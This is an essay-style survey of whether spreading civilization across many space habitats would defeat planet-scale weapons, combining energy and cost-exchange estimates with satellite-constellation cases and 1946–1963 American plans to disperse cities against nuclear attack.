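# Dispersing, hardening and duplicating habitats against planet-scale weapons

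## Planets, habitats and the claim that spreading out defeats large weapons

A planet-scale weapon could kill most life on a planet, or destroy the planet itself, in one attack. Nobody has built one, and the idea belongs to speculative strategy and the study of humanity's long-term survival. Planets would be easy targets because they are large, easy to see, and follow orbits that astronomers can compute far ahead. An attacker would know where to aim long in advance and, with enough energy, might need to hit only once.

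One proposed defense is dispersal, which means dividing people and industry among places far enough apart that no single strike can reach two of them. In concentrated settlement, most people and industry occupy one planet or a few large places. A habitat is any enclosed settlement off Earth, whether it flies freely, stands on a surface or lies underground. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), argues that a civilization spread over very many moving habitats would be almost impossible to destroy from a distance. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, has presented the same argument to a wider audience. By contrast, the essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Colder Wars* (2009), expects attackers to win.

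### Three kinds of attack

An attacker could push an asteroid onto a collision course with the planet. The asteroid's own mass and speed would do the damage, so the attacker has to supply only the push. The asteroid may take years to arrive, which gives the target time to notice it.

A relativistic projectile is a solid object sent at a large fraction of the speed of light to destroy by impact. It can be far smaller than an asteroid because each kilogram carries so much more energy, but the attacker must supply all of that energy at launch. It can carry sensors and small engines to correct its aim on the way. It travels slower than light, so a defender who sees the launch has some time to respond.

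A directed beam concentrates light or microwaves on its target, using power from collectors around a star. It travels at the speed of light, so no warning can arrive before it does. It also cannot turn after it has left, which makes beams especially sensitive to light lag, the delay between an event at the target and anything the attacker can do about it. If the target is one light-hour away, the attacker sees where it was an hour ago, and the beam takes another hour to get there. The attacker can predict where a planet will be in two hours or two thousand years, but a habitat with engines may have left its expected position by the time the beam arrives.

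### Habitats that could replace a planet

Most designs for free-flying habitats spin so that the outer wall presses up against people's feet as the ground does on Earth. The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed the best-known versions in the 1970s, the largest being cylinders several kilometres wide and some 30 kilometres long. A cylinder 6 kilometres wide would give people their Earth weight at the rim if it turned once about every 110 seconds. Such a habitat can in principle change its orbit, but its wall is a weakness. Nautilus reports that Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, considers space habitats extremely fragile because one large enough hole in a sealed colony could kill thousands.

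Settlers could instead dig into an asteroid or a moon, where the rock would stop radiation and some kinds of weapon. A small asteroid has almost no gravity, so residents might need a rotating section inside the rock. A buried habitat also loses most of its freedom to move, because it follows the orbit of the body around it, which an attacker can predict much like a planet's.

The largest scheme is a swarm of many habitats and solar collectors, each on its own orbit around a star, which together catch much of the star's light. Writers usually call the complete version a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A swarm has no single centre to hit, but everyone knows where its star is. Dispersal therefore protects the swarm as a whole from an asteroid, which can strike only one member at a time, but much less clearly from a beam that can sweep from one known orbit to the next. Millidge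 would treat anything tied to a star as expendable and move most people into habitats that carry their own hydrogen for fusion.

### Two energies

Blowing up a planet and killing what lives on it are tasks of very different size. To blow Earth apart, an attacker has to move every piece of it away from every other piece against gravity. For a uniform sphere of mass M and radius R, with G the gravitational constant, the energy needed is

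E = 3GM² / 5R

and for Earth this comes to about 2 × 10³² joules. Scientific American's *How Much Energy Would It Take to Blow Earth to Smithereens?* equates that with a sixtieth of the Sun's yearly output, or about six days of everything the Sun radiates in every direction. Earth is denser toward its centre than the formula assumes, so the true figure is somewhat higher, though of the same order.

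Ruining Earth's surface takes far less energy than blowing the planet apart. The usual benchmark is the asteroid that struck near Chicxulub in Mexico 66 million years ago and ended the age of the dinosaurs. Arbic, Johnson and Titov (2024), in *The tsunami triggered by the Chicxulub impact*, put the energy of the impact at 3 × 10²³ joules. Collins, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *A steeply-inclined trajectory for the Chicxulub impact*, simulated several impacts that would leave such a crater; one of them, by a body 17 kilometres across arriving at 12 kilometres per second, works out at about 5 × 10²³ joules. *Assessments of the energy, mass and size of the Chicxulub Impactor* (2014) gives a higher range, from 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 5.8 × 10²⁵ joules. A fair working figure is between 10²³ and 10²⁴ joules. Blowing Earth apart would take between two hundred million and two billion times as much.

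The gap matters for any estimate of the energy an attack requires. A beam carrying the Sun's whole output would deliver the Chicxulub energy in about a thousandth of a second, but would need those six days to take the planet apart. A projectile at nine-tenths of the speed of light carries about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules per kilogram, so one of roughly 2,600 tonnes would match Chicxulub, while blowing up Earth would take a rock about 11 kilometres across at the same speed. (Equal energy need not mean equal damage, since a small, very fast body would deposit its energy differently from a large, slow one.) Millidge imagines the stars of an entire galaxy feeding one beam of 10³⁵ watts, and estimates that it would vaporize Earth in ten microseconds. Wiblin also gives a time in microseconds. The division actually gives a millisecond or two, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. An attacker who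 only wants to kill the inhabitants has no reason to use enough energy to destroy the planet, so assuming that an attack requires 10³² joules would make a planet look vastly safer than it is.

Chicxulub also shows that a planet is a good target because its atmosphere can spread the damage from one impact around the world. Arbic and colleagues describe how rock thrown into the upper atmosphere fell back worldwide and heated the air for about an hour like an oven set to broil. Forests burned, soot then blocked sunlight for several years, and about 75% of species died out. Habitats with separate air supplies and millions of kilometres of vacuum between them have no shared atmosphere to spread damage this way.

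Even so, the benchmark does not prove that one impact would kill everyone, since mammals survived it. Researchers are also still studying how cold and dark the aftermath became. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction associated with the Chicxulub impact event* (2025) estimates that the impact released about 67 billion tonnes of sulphur, roughly a fifth of what earlier models had assumed, which would suggest a milder winter. It is not known whether some people with stored food and shelter could survive a strike of that size.

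### The argument

The case for dispersal has five premises:

1. A planet-scale weapon wastes most of its force on a small habitat.
2. An attacker must find and hit each habitat separately.
3. Doing so costs more than the attacker can afford or gain.
4. Enough people survive to rebuild.
5. No other attack reaches all the habitats at once.

Therefore planet-scale weapons lose their purpose.

Simple geometry supports the first premise. If a beam is just wide enough to cover the face of Earth, a cylinder 6 kilometres by 30 in its path catches between one and two millionths of the energy. Large weapons are therefore badly matched to small habitats, but this does not show that small habitats are hard to destroy. If that beam carried the full output of the Sun, the cylinder would still receive about two billion times the intensity of ordinary sunlight, which would kill everyone aboard. An attacker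 could also build a smaller, cheaper weapon suited to the target.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which distance makes plausible. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg, a researcher on the far future, says that a missile fired at someone on Mars today would take months to arrive, which gives the target months to move. He says orbits around Earth are different because everything there is close together, and lasers, missiles and debris are all a danger. A thousand habitats in Earth orbit might therefore not count as dispersed. The premise would also fail if attackers could succeed with area fire, which covers a whole region because the target's exact position is unknown. Area fire takes more resources the larger the volume it has to cover.

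The third premise concerns the cost-exchange ratio, which is what an attacker spends to destroy a target divided by what the defender spent to provide it. If a habitat costs 2 units to build and 10 to destroy, the ratio is 5, and the attacker loses more wealth than the defender does. Conditions are defence-dominant when the ratio is above 1 and offence-dominant when it is below 1. Even when the ratio favours the defender, the attacker may be able to afford the war. At a ratio of 5, an attacker ten times as rich as the defender could destroy every habitat and keep half its wealth. Whether it would gain by doing so is a separate question.

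The fourth premise requires redundancy, which means having enough duplicate settlements and skills that survivors can carry on and rebuild. Ten thousand habitats that all depend on one factory for a vital part would lack redundancy despite their number.

The fifth premise is the easiest to overlook because it concerns threats other than the weapon under discussion. A common-cause failure is one event or shared weakness that disables many supposedly separate settlements, such as a disease or a fault in common software. A self-replicating weapon, which builds copies of itself from local material, could in principle attack every habitat in turn with little extra effort from its maker. The objection that settlement multiplies attackers also bears on this premise. Millidge leaves espionage, cyberattack and the spread of hostile ideas out of the main analysis, commenting that cyber warfare between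 mature civilizations probably favours the defender. Sandberg even considers vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. He calls it a local problem because the expansion of the universe carries distant regions apart too fast for the collapse to reach them all, but this holds only on the very largest scales and would not help habitats around one star.

These proposals rarely rely on dispersal alone. Mobility means changing course so that an attacker cannot predict where a habitat will be, and concealment means keeping the attacker from learning where it is. Hardening makes a habitat harder to destroy when hit, for example by burying it. Active defence destroys or deflects a weapon before it arrives, and can protect a planet as well as a habitat. It is close to what the US military dictionary *JP 1-02* (2016) calls "active air defense"; the dictionary uses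 "active defense" to mean limited counterattacks to hold ground. Satellite planners make similar distinctions. A 2015 US Defense Department scheme, which *Evaluating Commercial Contributions to Space Domain Mission Assurance* (2019) adopts, groups disaggregation, distribution, diversification, protection, proliferation and deception as resilience, but counts reconstitution separately. That seems right for habitats too, since a settlement pattern may be hard to wipe out and still very slow to rebuild.

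### What "pointless" could mean

The conclusion can be read in three ways. The narrowest is that the weapon cannot kill everyone, whatever the attacker does. This would still hold if a civilization lost 99% of its habitats, provided the rest could sustain themselves.

A weapon that cannot kill a dispersed population may still win a war, because wars usually end before one side is dead. A government may give in because its losses have become unbearable. An attacker able to destroy one habitat a month could perhaps force a surrender while most of the population was unharmed, and might not have to fire at all if the threat was credible. Dispersal can defeat this use of the weapon only if the defenders keep both the means and the will to go on.

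The weapon may also not be worth using, depending on what the attacker wants. Millidge measures the attacker's gain mainly by the resources left to colonize afterwards, and finds that by this measure an attacker would lose more than it gained in a war between two mature civilizations. The same essay allows for attackers who hate the other side enough to ignore those losses, and for first strikes that take few resources because the target has not yet prepared. Attackers may also act out of fear. *Colder Wars* is about pre-emption, in which the attacker gains by removing a future threat, and counting captured resources leaves out that gain.

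About eight billion people live on Earth and a handful live in orbit. If a million people had moved into self-sufficient habitats and a weapon then killed everyone on Earth, civilization might continue, but only about one in eight thousand people would have survived. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future may count that as a success for dispersal, but it would protect almost no one now alive. As long as most people stay on Earth, it remains an obvious target for a planet-scale weapon. Wiblin, who describes humanity as a single-planet species, thinks it could almost certainly place backups on random orbits around the Solar System within a thousand years, and considers an alien attack in that time very unlikely.

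### Who holds which view

Millidge, who disclaims expertise in physics, argues from a war game between two neighbouring galaxies and concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage. Millidge expects the defender's advantage to be only small between neighbouring stars. Wiblin follows this analysis closely, so the two should not be counted as independent sources. Sandberg is more guarded and expects the advantage to shift back and forth between attacker and defender as the scale grows from Earth orbit to planets, stars and galaxies.

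Branwen considers asteroids and near-light-speed bodies and reaches the opposite conclusion, that "there is no percentage in trying to defend", but concedes in the same essay that the balance between an armed asteroid and a planet's defences is unclear. The essay considers only planets as targets, and Millidge largely agrees about those, since he también regards anything on a predictable orbit as easy to hit and wants people to move elsewhere. They disagree mainly about interception. Millidge thinks a defender can deflect incoming projectiles with little effort, while Branwen doubts that anything can stop a large, fast body, particularly an armed one.

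## Dispersal: what many separate targets cost an attacker

Whether two habitats are dispersed depends on the weapon as well as on the distance between them. A weapon's lethal radius is the greatest distance at which it still destroys a given target. Two habitats count as dispersed against a weapon if they are more than twice its lethal radius apart, because no single strike can then destroy both. The same habitats may be too close together against a larger weapon. Planners who hoped to protect cities from the atomic bomb by spreading them out also struggled with this problem.

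The radius varies with the target too. Snyder, Putney and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non-Military Satellites*, a RAND review of the public literature, give a formula for the X-rays that a nuclear explosion sends out in space, where there is no air to absorb them:

F = 2.3 × 10¹¹ × Y / r²

F is the energy reaching each square metre, in joules, Y is the yield in kilotons and r is the distance in metres. Sensitive satellite electronics are at risk above about 0.4 joules per square metre, and heat begins to damage surfaces such as solar panels above about 400 joules per square metre. A one-megaton bomb would exceed the first threshold out to roughly 24,000 kilometres and the second out to roughly 760 kilometres. The damage radius would be much smaller for a habitat with walls thick enough to stop cosmic rays.

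Suppose Earth's eight billion people lived in 800,000 habitats of 10,000 each. If the habitats all shared one circular orbit at Earth's distance from the Sun, they would be only about 1,200 kilometres apart, and a one-megaton burst could damage unprotected electronics on some 40 of them. If they were spread evenly over the flat region between the orbits of Earth and Mars, they would be about 340,000 kilometres apart, nearly the distance from Earth to the Moon, and the same bomb could damage the electronics of only one. A 50-megaton bomb, about the size of the largest ever tested, could just reach the electronics of two if it went off halfway between them.

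### How many shots

Suppose there are N habitats and each shot destroys its target with probability p, independently of the others. An attacker who can see whether a shot worked before firing again needs 1/p shots per habitat on average, so destroying a fraction f of them takes

S = fN / p

An attacker who has to fire everything at once will waste shots on habitats that are already dead. A habitat survives n shots with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which means that the expected fraction destroyed is f = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Solving for n and multiplying by N gives

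S = N × ln(1 − f) / ln(1 − p)

provided f is at least p. (For a smaller fraction, one shot each at some of the habitats is enough, and the first formula applies.) No finite number of shots makes f equal to 1. An attacker who wants no survivors can only keep firing until the expected number of surviving habitats falls below one.

For 800,000 habitats, the number of shots in millions is:

| Chance that a shot succeeds | All destroyed, results seen | 99% destroyed, results unseen | Fewer than one survivor expected, results unseen |
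|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 35 | 104 |

An attacker who cannot see the results needs many extra shots to destroy the last few habitats. If each shot has an even chance of destroying its target, seven shots at each habitat would still leave about 6,250 of them, and it takes 20 at each to bring the expected number below one. Waiting to see the results before firing again saves a great many shots, but light lag and the next shot's travel time give the survivors time to move. These figures also favour the attacker by assuming that each shot's chance of hitting is independent. If the attacker has the wrong position for a habitat, all the shots at it may miss.

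### What it takes in energy

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that one megaton (4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules) delivered to a habitat is enough to destroy it. Destroying all 800,000 would then take about 3.4 × 10²¹ joules, which is between five and six years of humanity's present energy use and roughly a hundredth of the energy of the Chicxulub impact (3 × 10²³ joules). Firing 20 shots at every habitat would raise the total to 6.7 × 10²² joules, still less than a quarter of Chicxulub. The total exceeds Chicxulub only if the attacker fires blind and nine shots in ten fail.

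On these figures, moving everyone into habitats would by itself lower the energy an attacker needs per person, from about 4 × 10¹³ joules on a planet to 4 × 10¹¹ in a habitat, because most of the energy of an asteroid impact goes into rock, water and air. The comparison somewhat overstates the habitats' disadvantage, since an attacker could also divide its energy among a planet's cities instead of relying on one impact.

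Smaller habitats would not obviously help. If each held about 110 people, hitting every one with a megaton would take as much energy in total as the Chicxulub impact, but a habitat that small could presumably be destroyed with much less. Dividing the population further increases the total energy an attacker needs only if the attacker cannot make its shots any smaller.

Dispersal protects habitats by multiplying the attacker's tasks. The attacker must find 800,000 objects instead of one planet, predict where each will be and hit each one. At a thousand successful shots a day, hitting them all would take more than two years.

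### Weapons that can be divided

The first premise, that a planet-scale weapon wastes most of its force on a small habitat, holds for a weapon built in one piece. But an industry able to build one planet-killer could probably build many small projectiles instead. A one-kilogram projectile at 30% of the speed of light carries about one megaton of energy. The 2,600-tonne relativistic projectile would match the energy of the Chicxulub impact, and an attacker could use that same energy to launch some 70 million one-kilogram projectiles, about 90 for every habitat.

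Ninety shots at each habitat would be far more than enough if half of them hit. If only one in ten hit and the attacker could not see the results, 60 or 70 habitats would survive, with more than 600,000 people in them. So the first premise helps the defender little against a weapon of this kind, and survival depends much more on how often the shots miss.

The need for guidance limits how small an attacker can make its projectiles. Each one needs sensors, a power supply and some way to steer, and these may not fit into a kilogram. If the smallest workable projectile weighs 100 kilograms, launching it takes a hundred times as much energy as launching a one-kilogram projectile at the same speed, and the attacker no longer has enough energy to send one to every habitat. It could keep the energy at one megaton per projectile by launching at 3% of the speed of light. The projectile would then take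 about 33 hours to cover a light-hour instead of a little over three, which gives the target ten times as long to notice it and move away.

Asteroids are harder to divide among many targets. At 30 kilometres per second, a rock needs a mass of about 9,300 tonnes to carry one megaton of kinetic energy, and the attacker would have to find and steer one for each habitat. An attacker can easily divide a beam weapon's fire among many habitats and, with power to spare, widen the beam to cover a whole area.

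### The price of a projectile and the price of a habitat

Energy is only part of what an attacker pays. Let H be the price of a habitat, c the price of one guided projectile including its launch, and s the price of finding one habitat and keeping track of it. For an attacker who can see results, the cost-exchange ratio is

R = (s + c/p) / H

Suppose a habitat costs 1,000 units, finding it costs 100, and half of all shots succeed. If each projectile costs 10 units, the attacker spends an average of 120 units to destroy a habitat, so R is 0.12. The two sides break even when a projectile costs 450 units, and at 2,000 units R is 4.1, so the attacker spends about four times what it destroys. If the attacker must fire 20 shots at every habitat, the break-even price falls to 45 units per projectile. Where projectiles are very cheap, most of the attacker's money goes on searching (100 of the 120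 units in the first example), and a defender would gain more from hiding its habitats than from making projectiles miss.

Nobody knows what a habitat or a projectile would cost. A habitat has to keep 10,000 people alive for decades, and the residents alone would weigh about 600 tonnes, while a projectile only has to work once. This suggests that projectiles would be much cheaper. But a one-megaton shot carries more energy than 10,000 people use in five years at today's average rate, and if the launcher wasted nine-tenths of its power, firing the shot would take more energy than they use in fifty years.

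Automation need not change the ratio. If machines make habitats, projectiles and search telescopes all a hundred times cheaper, R stays the same and both sides can afford a hundred times as much. The ratio would change if one side's costs fell faster than the other's. In the extreme case, prices fall until they reflect only energy and raw materials. Making a kilogram of steel from ore takes roughly 20 million joules, so the energy of a one-megaton shot would make about 210,000 tonnes, or 21 tonnes for each resident. A steel habitat lighter than that would take less energy to build than to destroy, and a heavier one would take more. With the wasteful launcher, that threshold would be ten times higher. Habitats could plausibly fall on either side of it, so full automation doesn't settle whether attacker or defender has the advantage.

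The ratio also leaves out the residents' deaths. A defender might replace habitats for less than the attacker spends destroying them, but 10,000 people would still die with each habitat lost.

### Satellite constellations

The nearest real case is in Earth orbit, where companies and governments have begun to replace a few expensive satellites with constellations, groups of many cheap ones that do a job together. Fewer than 2,000 satellites were working at the start of 2019, according to Space Daily's *At the start of 2019, fewer than 2,000 active satellites circled Earth* (2026). By 26 November 2026 there were 17,316, of which 11,177 belonged to SpaceX's internet service Starlink, according to Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026). Among its rivals, OneWeb has more than 600 satellites and Amazon plans about 7,700, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Is Going Public but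 Without Starlink There Is No Story*.

Van Son argues in *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain* that cheap satellites have given defenders the advantage in space. Strategists used to assume that attackers had it, because satellites follow predictable orbits and armour is heavy to launch. Van Son estimates that each Starlink in orbit costs $1.84 million, counting up to $500,000 for the satellite and a fiftieth of a $67 million rocket launch. An SM-3, the missile the United States used to destroy one of its own satellites in 2008, costs about $9.5 million, so the cost-exchange ratio is about 5 in the defender's favour. At those prices, the missiles needed to shoot down all of today's Starlinks would cost $106 billion, even if none missed, while the satellites are worth about $21 billion.

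The result depends heavily on the prices, which date from about 2022 and are for an American missile and an American satellite. The US Space Development Agency, which is building a military constellation, was paying more for its satellites. Vergun's *Global Missile Defense From Space Got More Affordable, DOD Official Says* reports a contract price of $14.1 million each. At that price, the ratio for an SM-3 is about 0.7, so the missile is cheaper than the satellite. But Derek Tournear, then the agency's director, called its satellites "more affordable than the missiles that you need to shoot them down" in ExecutiveGov's *SDA's Derek Tournear on Building Resilience in Space Through Satellite Proliferation* (2023). Both can be right only if the satellites had become cheaper by then or Tournear had a more expensive missile in mind.

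A better argument for constellations than unit prices is that they can keep working after losing many satellites. Burdette (2025), a political scientist who studied a possible war over Taiwan, thinks analysts should judge the whole constellation rather than the single satellite. By Burdette's account, an attacker needs weapons that work against the particular target, enough of them, and the ability to use them before the war is decided. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and India have carried out destructive anti-satellite tests, according to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a discussion at a Washington research institute, but a successful test meets only the first of these conditions. Burdette expects that even if China destroyed half of America's imaging satellites, the rest would still pass overhead regularly.

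This way of counting suits satellites better than people. A network can lose a tenth of its satellites and still provide nearly the same service, but if a civilization of eight billion loses a tenth of its habitats, 800 million people die, however well the remaining habitats function.

### A nuclear explosion in orbit

Tournear was confident that large numbers of satellites defeat any weapon that has to strike them one by one. A nuclear explosion was different, and in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Launching a Nuclear Weapon in Space Would Be ‘Attack on the World’*, Tournear calls it "not quite a common mode failure, but it's closer." The agency did not plan to redesign its satellites to survive a nuclear explosion.

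Most of the difference comes from lethal radius. If the 11,177 Starlinks were spread evenly at an altitude of 550 kilometres, they would be about 230 kilometres apart, which is plenty of spacing against a missile that has to hit its target. Snyder and colleagues calculate that a bomb of only 15 kilotons, exploding at 400 kilometres, would put satellites at risk out to about 2,900 kilometres. That range covers around 4% of low Earth orbit, the band below 2,000 kilometres where most satellites fly. A 110-kiloton bomb would threaten everything in its line of sight, about 20% of the band. Larger bombs would reach no more satellites this way, because Earth blocks the rest.

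Jonathan's Space Pages lists 16,274 working satellites in low orbit, so a fifth would be about 3,300. At Van Son's price, they would be worth $6 billion, and even a $1 billion weapon that destroyed them all would cost only about one-sixth as much as the satellites. A higher explosion would have a direct line of sight to more satellites. A speaker in CSIS's *Nukes in Space* makes this point about an explosion at 2,000 kilometres, the altitude at which analysts believed Russia was testing a device.

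The slower effect also reaches satellites on the other side of Earth. The bomb's radioactive debris gives off fast electrons, which Earth's magnetic field traps. They bounce between north and south while drifting eastward, and within hours they form a shell around the planet. Every satellite whose orbit crosses the shell receives a dose of radiation on each pass. After Starfish Prime, a 1.4-megaton American test at 400 kilometres in 1962, the trapped electrons had a mean lifetime of about a year and a half. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in electrons would cut a satellite's expected life from five years to about six months, and a thousandfold increase in dose would cut it to a few days.

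Estimates of the total loss differ widely. Garretson (2026), in *Resilience from Above*, expects nearly every satellite in low orbit to fail within a week, followed by cascading collisions, although the same essay also says that everything there may be destroyed within a month. Snyder and colleagues are more cautious, because some orbits largely avoid the shell and a single explosion might not produce enough electrons in enough places to disable every satellite. Their estimate seems more reliable, since they work through the physics and Garretson is mainly arguing for industry on the Moon. However, they considered only one bomb, and several could do considerably more damage.

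Neither Garretson nor Snyder and colleagues expect a quick recovery, because launching new satellites would have to wait until the radiation had decayed, which could take months or years. Garretson thinks experimental methods of clearing the electrons might cut a wait of a year and a half down to several months. Shielding helps against X-rays and electrons, but Snyder and colleagues judge that protecting commercial satellites adequately would cost too much, and no practical shield stops neutrons or gamma rays.

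The growth of constellations may have made such a weapon more attractive. Stein (2026), in *Taking LEO Off the Board*, draws this conclusion from Russian military writers, who treat Starlink as a legitimate target and look for ways to disable many satellites together. Some of their proposals need no explosion, such as putting jamming satellites into the same orbits as Starlink, where in theory a single one could disrupt the whole constellation. A nuclear explosion would harm Russia's own satellites too, which deters Russia, but less than it would deter a country with more satellites. The head of US Space Command told a newspaper in April 2026 that Russia was thinking about placing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon in orbit (Washington Examiner, *Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns*, 2026). Russia might not have to use it. An American Foreign Policy Council study,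 summarized in *In the USA, they simulated a Russian nuclear explosion in space*, considers the possibility that Moscow could threaten Starlink to make Washington or SpaceX limit their support for Ukraine.

Habitats in orbit around the Sun would be much less exposed to this kind of attack. At an average spacing of 340,000 kilometres, X-rays from a one-megaton burst midway between two habitats would be about fifty times too weak to threaten even unprotected electronics. The habitats would also be outside any planetary magnetic field that could trap the electrons. Habitats in low Earth orbit would be inside Earth's field, as the satellites are, and Snyder and colleagues point out that people are more sensitive to radiation than hardware is.

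## Plans to disperse cities against nuclear weapons, 1946 to 1963

Satellite constellations show how dispersal works for expendable machines. The nearest precedent for dispersing people is a series of American plans from the early nuclear age. Physicists, economists and defence analysts asked whether the United States could spread out its cities until an attacker with atomic bombs had few targets worth hitting. The country carried out only a small part of what they proposed, but their estimates are a better guide than most speculation about space because the planners had to account for existing cities and a real weapon.

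### The 1946 proposal

Dispersal appealed partly because the alternatives looked poor. In a 1946 essay reprinted by Air Force Magazine, the strategist Bernard Brodie doubted that anyone could build adequate shelters against the atomic bomb, and thought evacuating cities in a crisis would be almost as hard.

In April 1946 the economists Jacob Marschak and Lawrence Klein and the physicist Edward Teller, all at the University of Chicago, published "Dispersal of Cities and Industries" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to a summary by the bookseller Ptak (2010), they wanted to empty every American city with more than 50,000 people. The residents would move to new communities along lines that formed a rough grid across the country, bending where the terrain required it. Industry would move too, preferably underground. Marschak, Klein and Teller would have liked to put the cities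 underground as well, but gave up the idea as too expensive.

They expected the plan to take ten years, cost about $200 billion, nearly a year's US economic output at the time, and include building 20 million homes. Ptak ridicules the plan, thinks the cost estimate was far too low, and doubts that the country had enough builders or materials.

### The Chicago memoranda

The physicist Leo Szilard's papers at UC San Diego contain more detailed estimates. Szilard worked at the University of Chicago's atomic laboratory until June 1946, according to UC San Diego's *Leo Szilard Papers* (2005). One folder holds several memoranda on dispersal, none clearly dated. One quotes General Thomas Farrell's first report on the damage at Hiroshima, which Farrell inspected in September 1945, so that memorandum dates from then or later. The others also seem to come from the first months after the war. Klein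 signed one, the Chicago sociologist Louis Wirth signed another, and *Dispersal of Population, Government and Industries* is unsigned.

Klein estimated that the country would have to rebuild $43 billion of housing, $59 billion of factories and other private buildings, and $30 billion of public buildings, a total of $132 billion in 1934 prices. Consumer prices rose by about 45% between 1934 and 1946, which would raise the total to roughly $190 billion, so the published $200 billion may be the same estimate in more recent prices. According to the press report *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Szilard also gave a Senate committee a figure of $200 billion, spread evenly over ten years, and thought the Soviet Union could finish in two or three years.

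Klein thought the country could afford $13 billion a year, because this was less than a third of peak wartime spending on munitions and construction, and that the work would help prevent a postwar slump. But by Klein's figures the construction industry had never done more than $11 billion of work in a year, and it would have had to keep up ordinary building as well. The estimate also leaves out land, demolition and what Klein called the psychic costs of breaking up communities.

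Wirth worked out a smaller programme that would cost about $15 billion a year for ten years and leave no city with more than 100,000 people. The 92 cities above that limit would become 378 cities, 286 of them new. With a limit of 50,000, the country would need 703 new cities. Wirth warned that ordinary suburbs would not work, because they touch the central city and one another. The new towns would need open country between them, and the government would have to keep it open indefinitely, probably by owning all urban and industrial land. Wirth thought this would require either a revised constitution or a national emergency with no set end.

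The memorandum also shows why planners liked long, thin cities. Farrell reported that the Hiroshima bomb had pulverized everything within a mile and a quarter. A circle of that radius covers 4.9 square miles, but only 2.4 square miles of it would fall inside a city one mile wide. Wirth thought a ribbon one mile by five could hold 50,000 people. The same bomb would flatten about half of that ribbon, but almost all of a round city with the same area. Another layout consisted of largely self-sufficient communities about five miles apart.

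The unsigned memorandum considered more extreme dispersal and concluded that it was hopeless. If the 66 million Americans in towns of 10,000 or more moved into towns of exactly 10,000, an attacker would need about 6,600 bombs. Twenty plutonium plants at $250 million each could make 1,000 bombs a year, and the Soviet Union could easily afford them, according to the memorandum. That is $5 million of plant for each bomb of yearly output. Wirth's programme would have cost about $520 million for each new city, so the cost-exchange ratio would have heavily favoured the attacker, even with a generous allowance for bombers.

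Neither writer was neutral, since both wanted an international authority to control the bomb. The unsigned author also complained that any promise of escape weakened the argument for world government, but that author's figures do not depend on those politics. In the same memorandum, the author gave 25 years as a realistic time for the move and expected that, within ten, a single bomb might devastate an area as wide as the gap between towns.

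### RAND and the hydrogen bomb

The United States was about to test its first hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, when Hitch and Capron (1952), in *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense*, returned to the question. They worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. They compared the fission bombs already in stock with hydrogen bombs of up to 25 megatons, and estimated how many Americans would die if an attacker chose its aiming points to kill as many people as possible:

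| Bombs on American cities | Deaths from 150-kiloton fission bombs | Deaths from 25-megaton hydrogen bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 million | 17 million |
| 25 | 6 million | 27 million |
| 50 | 9 million | 34 million |

The figures assume no warning, special shelters or evacuation, and Hitch and Capron offered them as a measure of the weapon's power, not a forecast. Even 250 fission bombs would kill about 20 million people, slightly fewer than 15 of the hydrogen bombs would. Accuracy would also matter much less with hydrogen bombs. With average aim, a 150-kiloton bomb would have an 11% chance of destroying a strongly built target, compared with 98% for a 25-megaton bomb.

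A 25-megaton bomb would collapse all housing within seven miles (11 kilometres). Most cities' main built-up areas were shorter than that from end to end, so an attacker who aimed at a factory would destroy the city around it as well. The layouts in Wirth's memorandum would also fail against such a bomb. In a grid of communities five miles apart, a bomb on one would flatten the housing in its four nearest neighbours too, and a five-mile ribbon would lose all its housing.

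Hitch and Capron concluded that general dispersal of cities and industry was not feasible and would probably do little to reduce the country's vulnerability. Their most concrete reason was cost. If Americans held consumption steady and put the rest of their output into the move, including what they were spending on new weapons, by 1960 they would have a dispersed economy somewhat smaller than the one they started with.

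They also expected the attacker to respond. If the government spent ten years breaking up cities, the Soviet Union could aim at essential industries instead, because steelworks would not necessarily move with the people. Forty-two plants made 80% of American steel, and about a dozen made all the aluminium. If the government dispersed the plants instead, the cities would remain almost as exposed as before. Hydrogen bombs also seemed likely to become cheap and plentiful, so without air defences the Soviet Union could easily build bombs faster than Americans could build towns.

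Their last objection was political. They saw only two ways to bring about general dispersal, and they considered both unacceptable. Officials in Washington could decide where every plant should go, or the government could frighten people into moving on their own initiative.

The finding about cost is better supported than the one about protection. Hitch and Capron calculated what bombs would do to existing cities but not how many people would survive in dispersed ones, and they admitted that hardly anyone had studied the subject. They supported selective dispersal, especially of bombers and other military forces. They also preferred stockpiling weapons and supplies to moving factories, because a protected stockpile remains useful whichever targets the enemy chooses.

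### Abt's case for moderate dispersal

Clark Abt, an analyst at the defence contractor Raytheon, was more favourable to dispersal. His study for the Department of Defense, *Military Technology and the Survival of Cities* (1963), found that moderate urban dispersal combined with fallout shelters would save lives more cheaply than blast shelters or active defence.

Abt began by comparing the number of communities with the number of missiles. If every missile destroys one community, and M missiles strike a population P living in communities of equal size, the largest community that still lets a fraction s of the people survive is

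size = P(1 − s) / M

If 200 million Americans lived in 2,000 communities of 100,000 people each, half of them would survive an attack by 1,000 Soviet missiles. If arms control cut the number of missiles to 100, half would survive in communities of a million, and 95% would survive in communities of 100,000. The calculation assumes that no missile fails and that no explosion reaches two communities.

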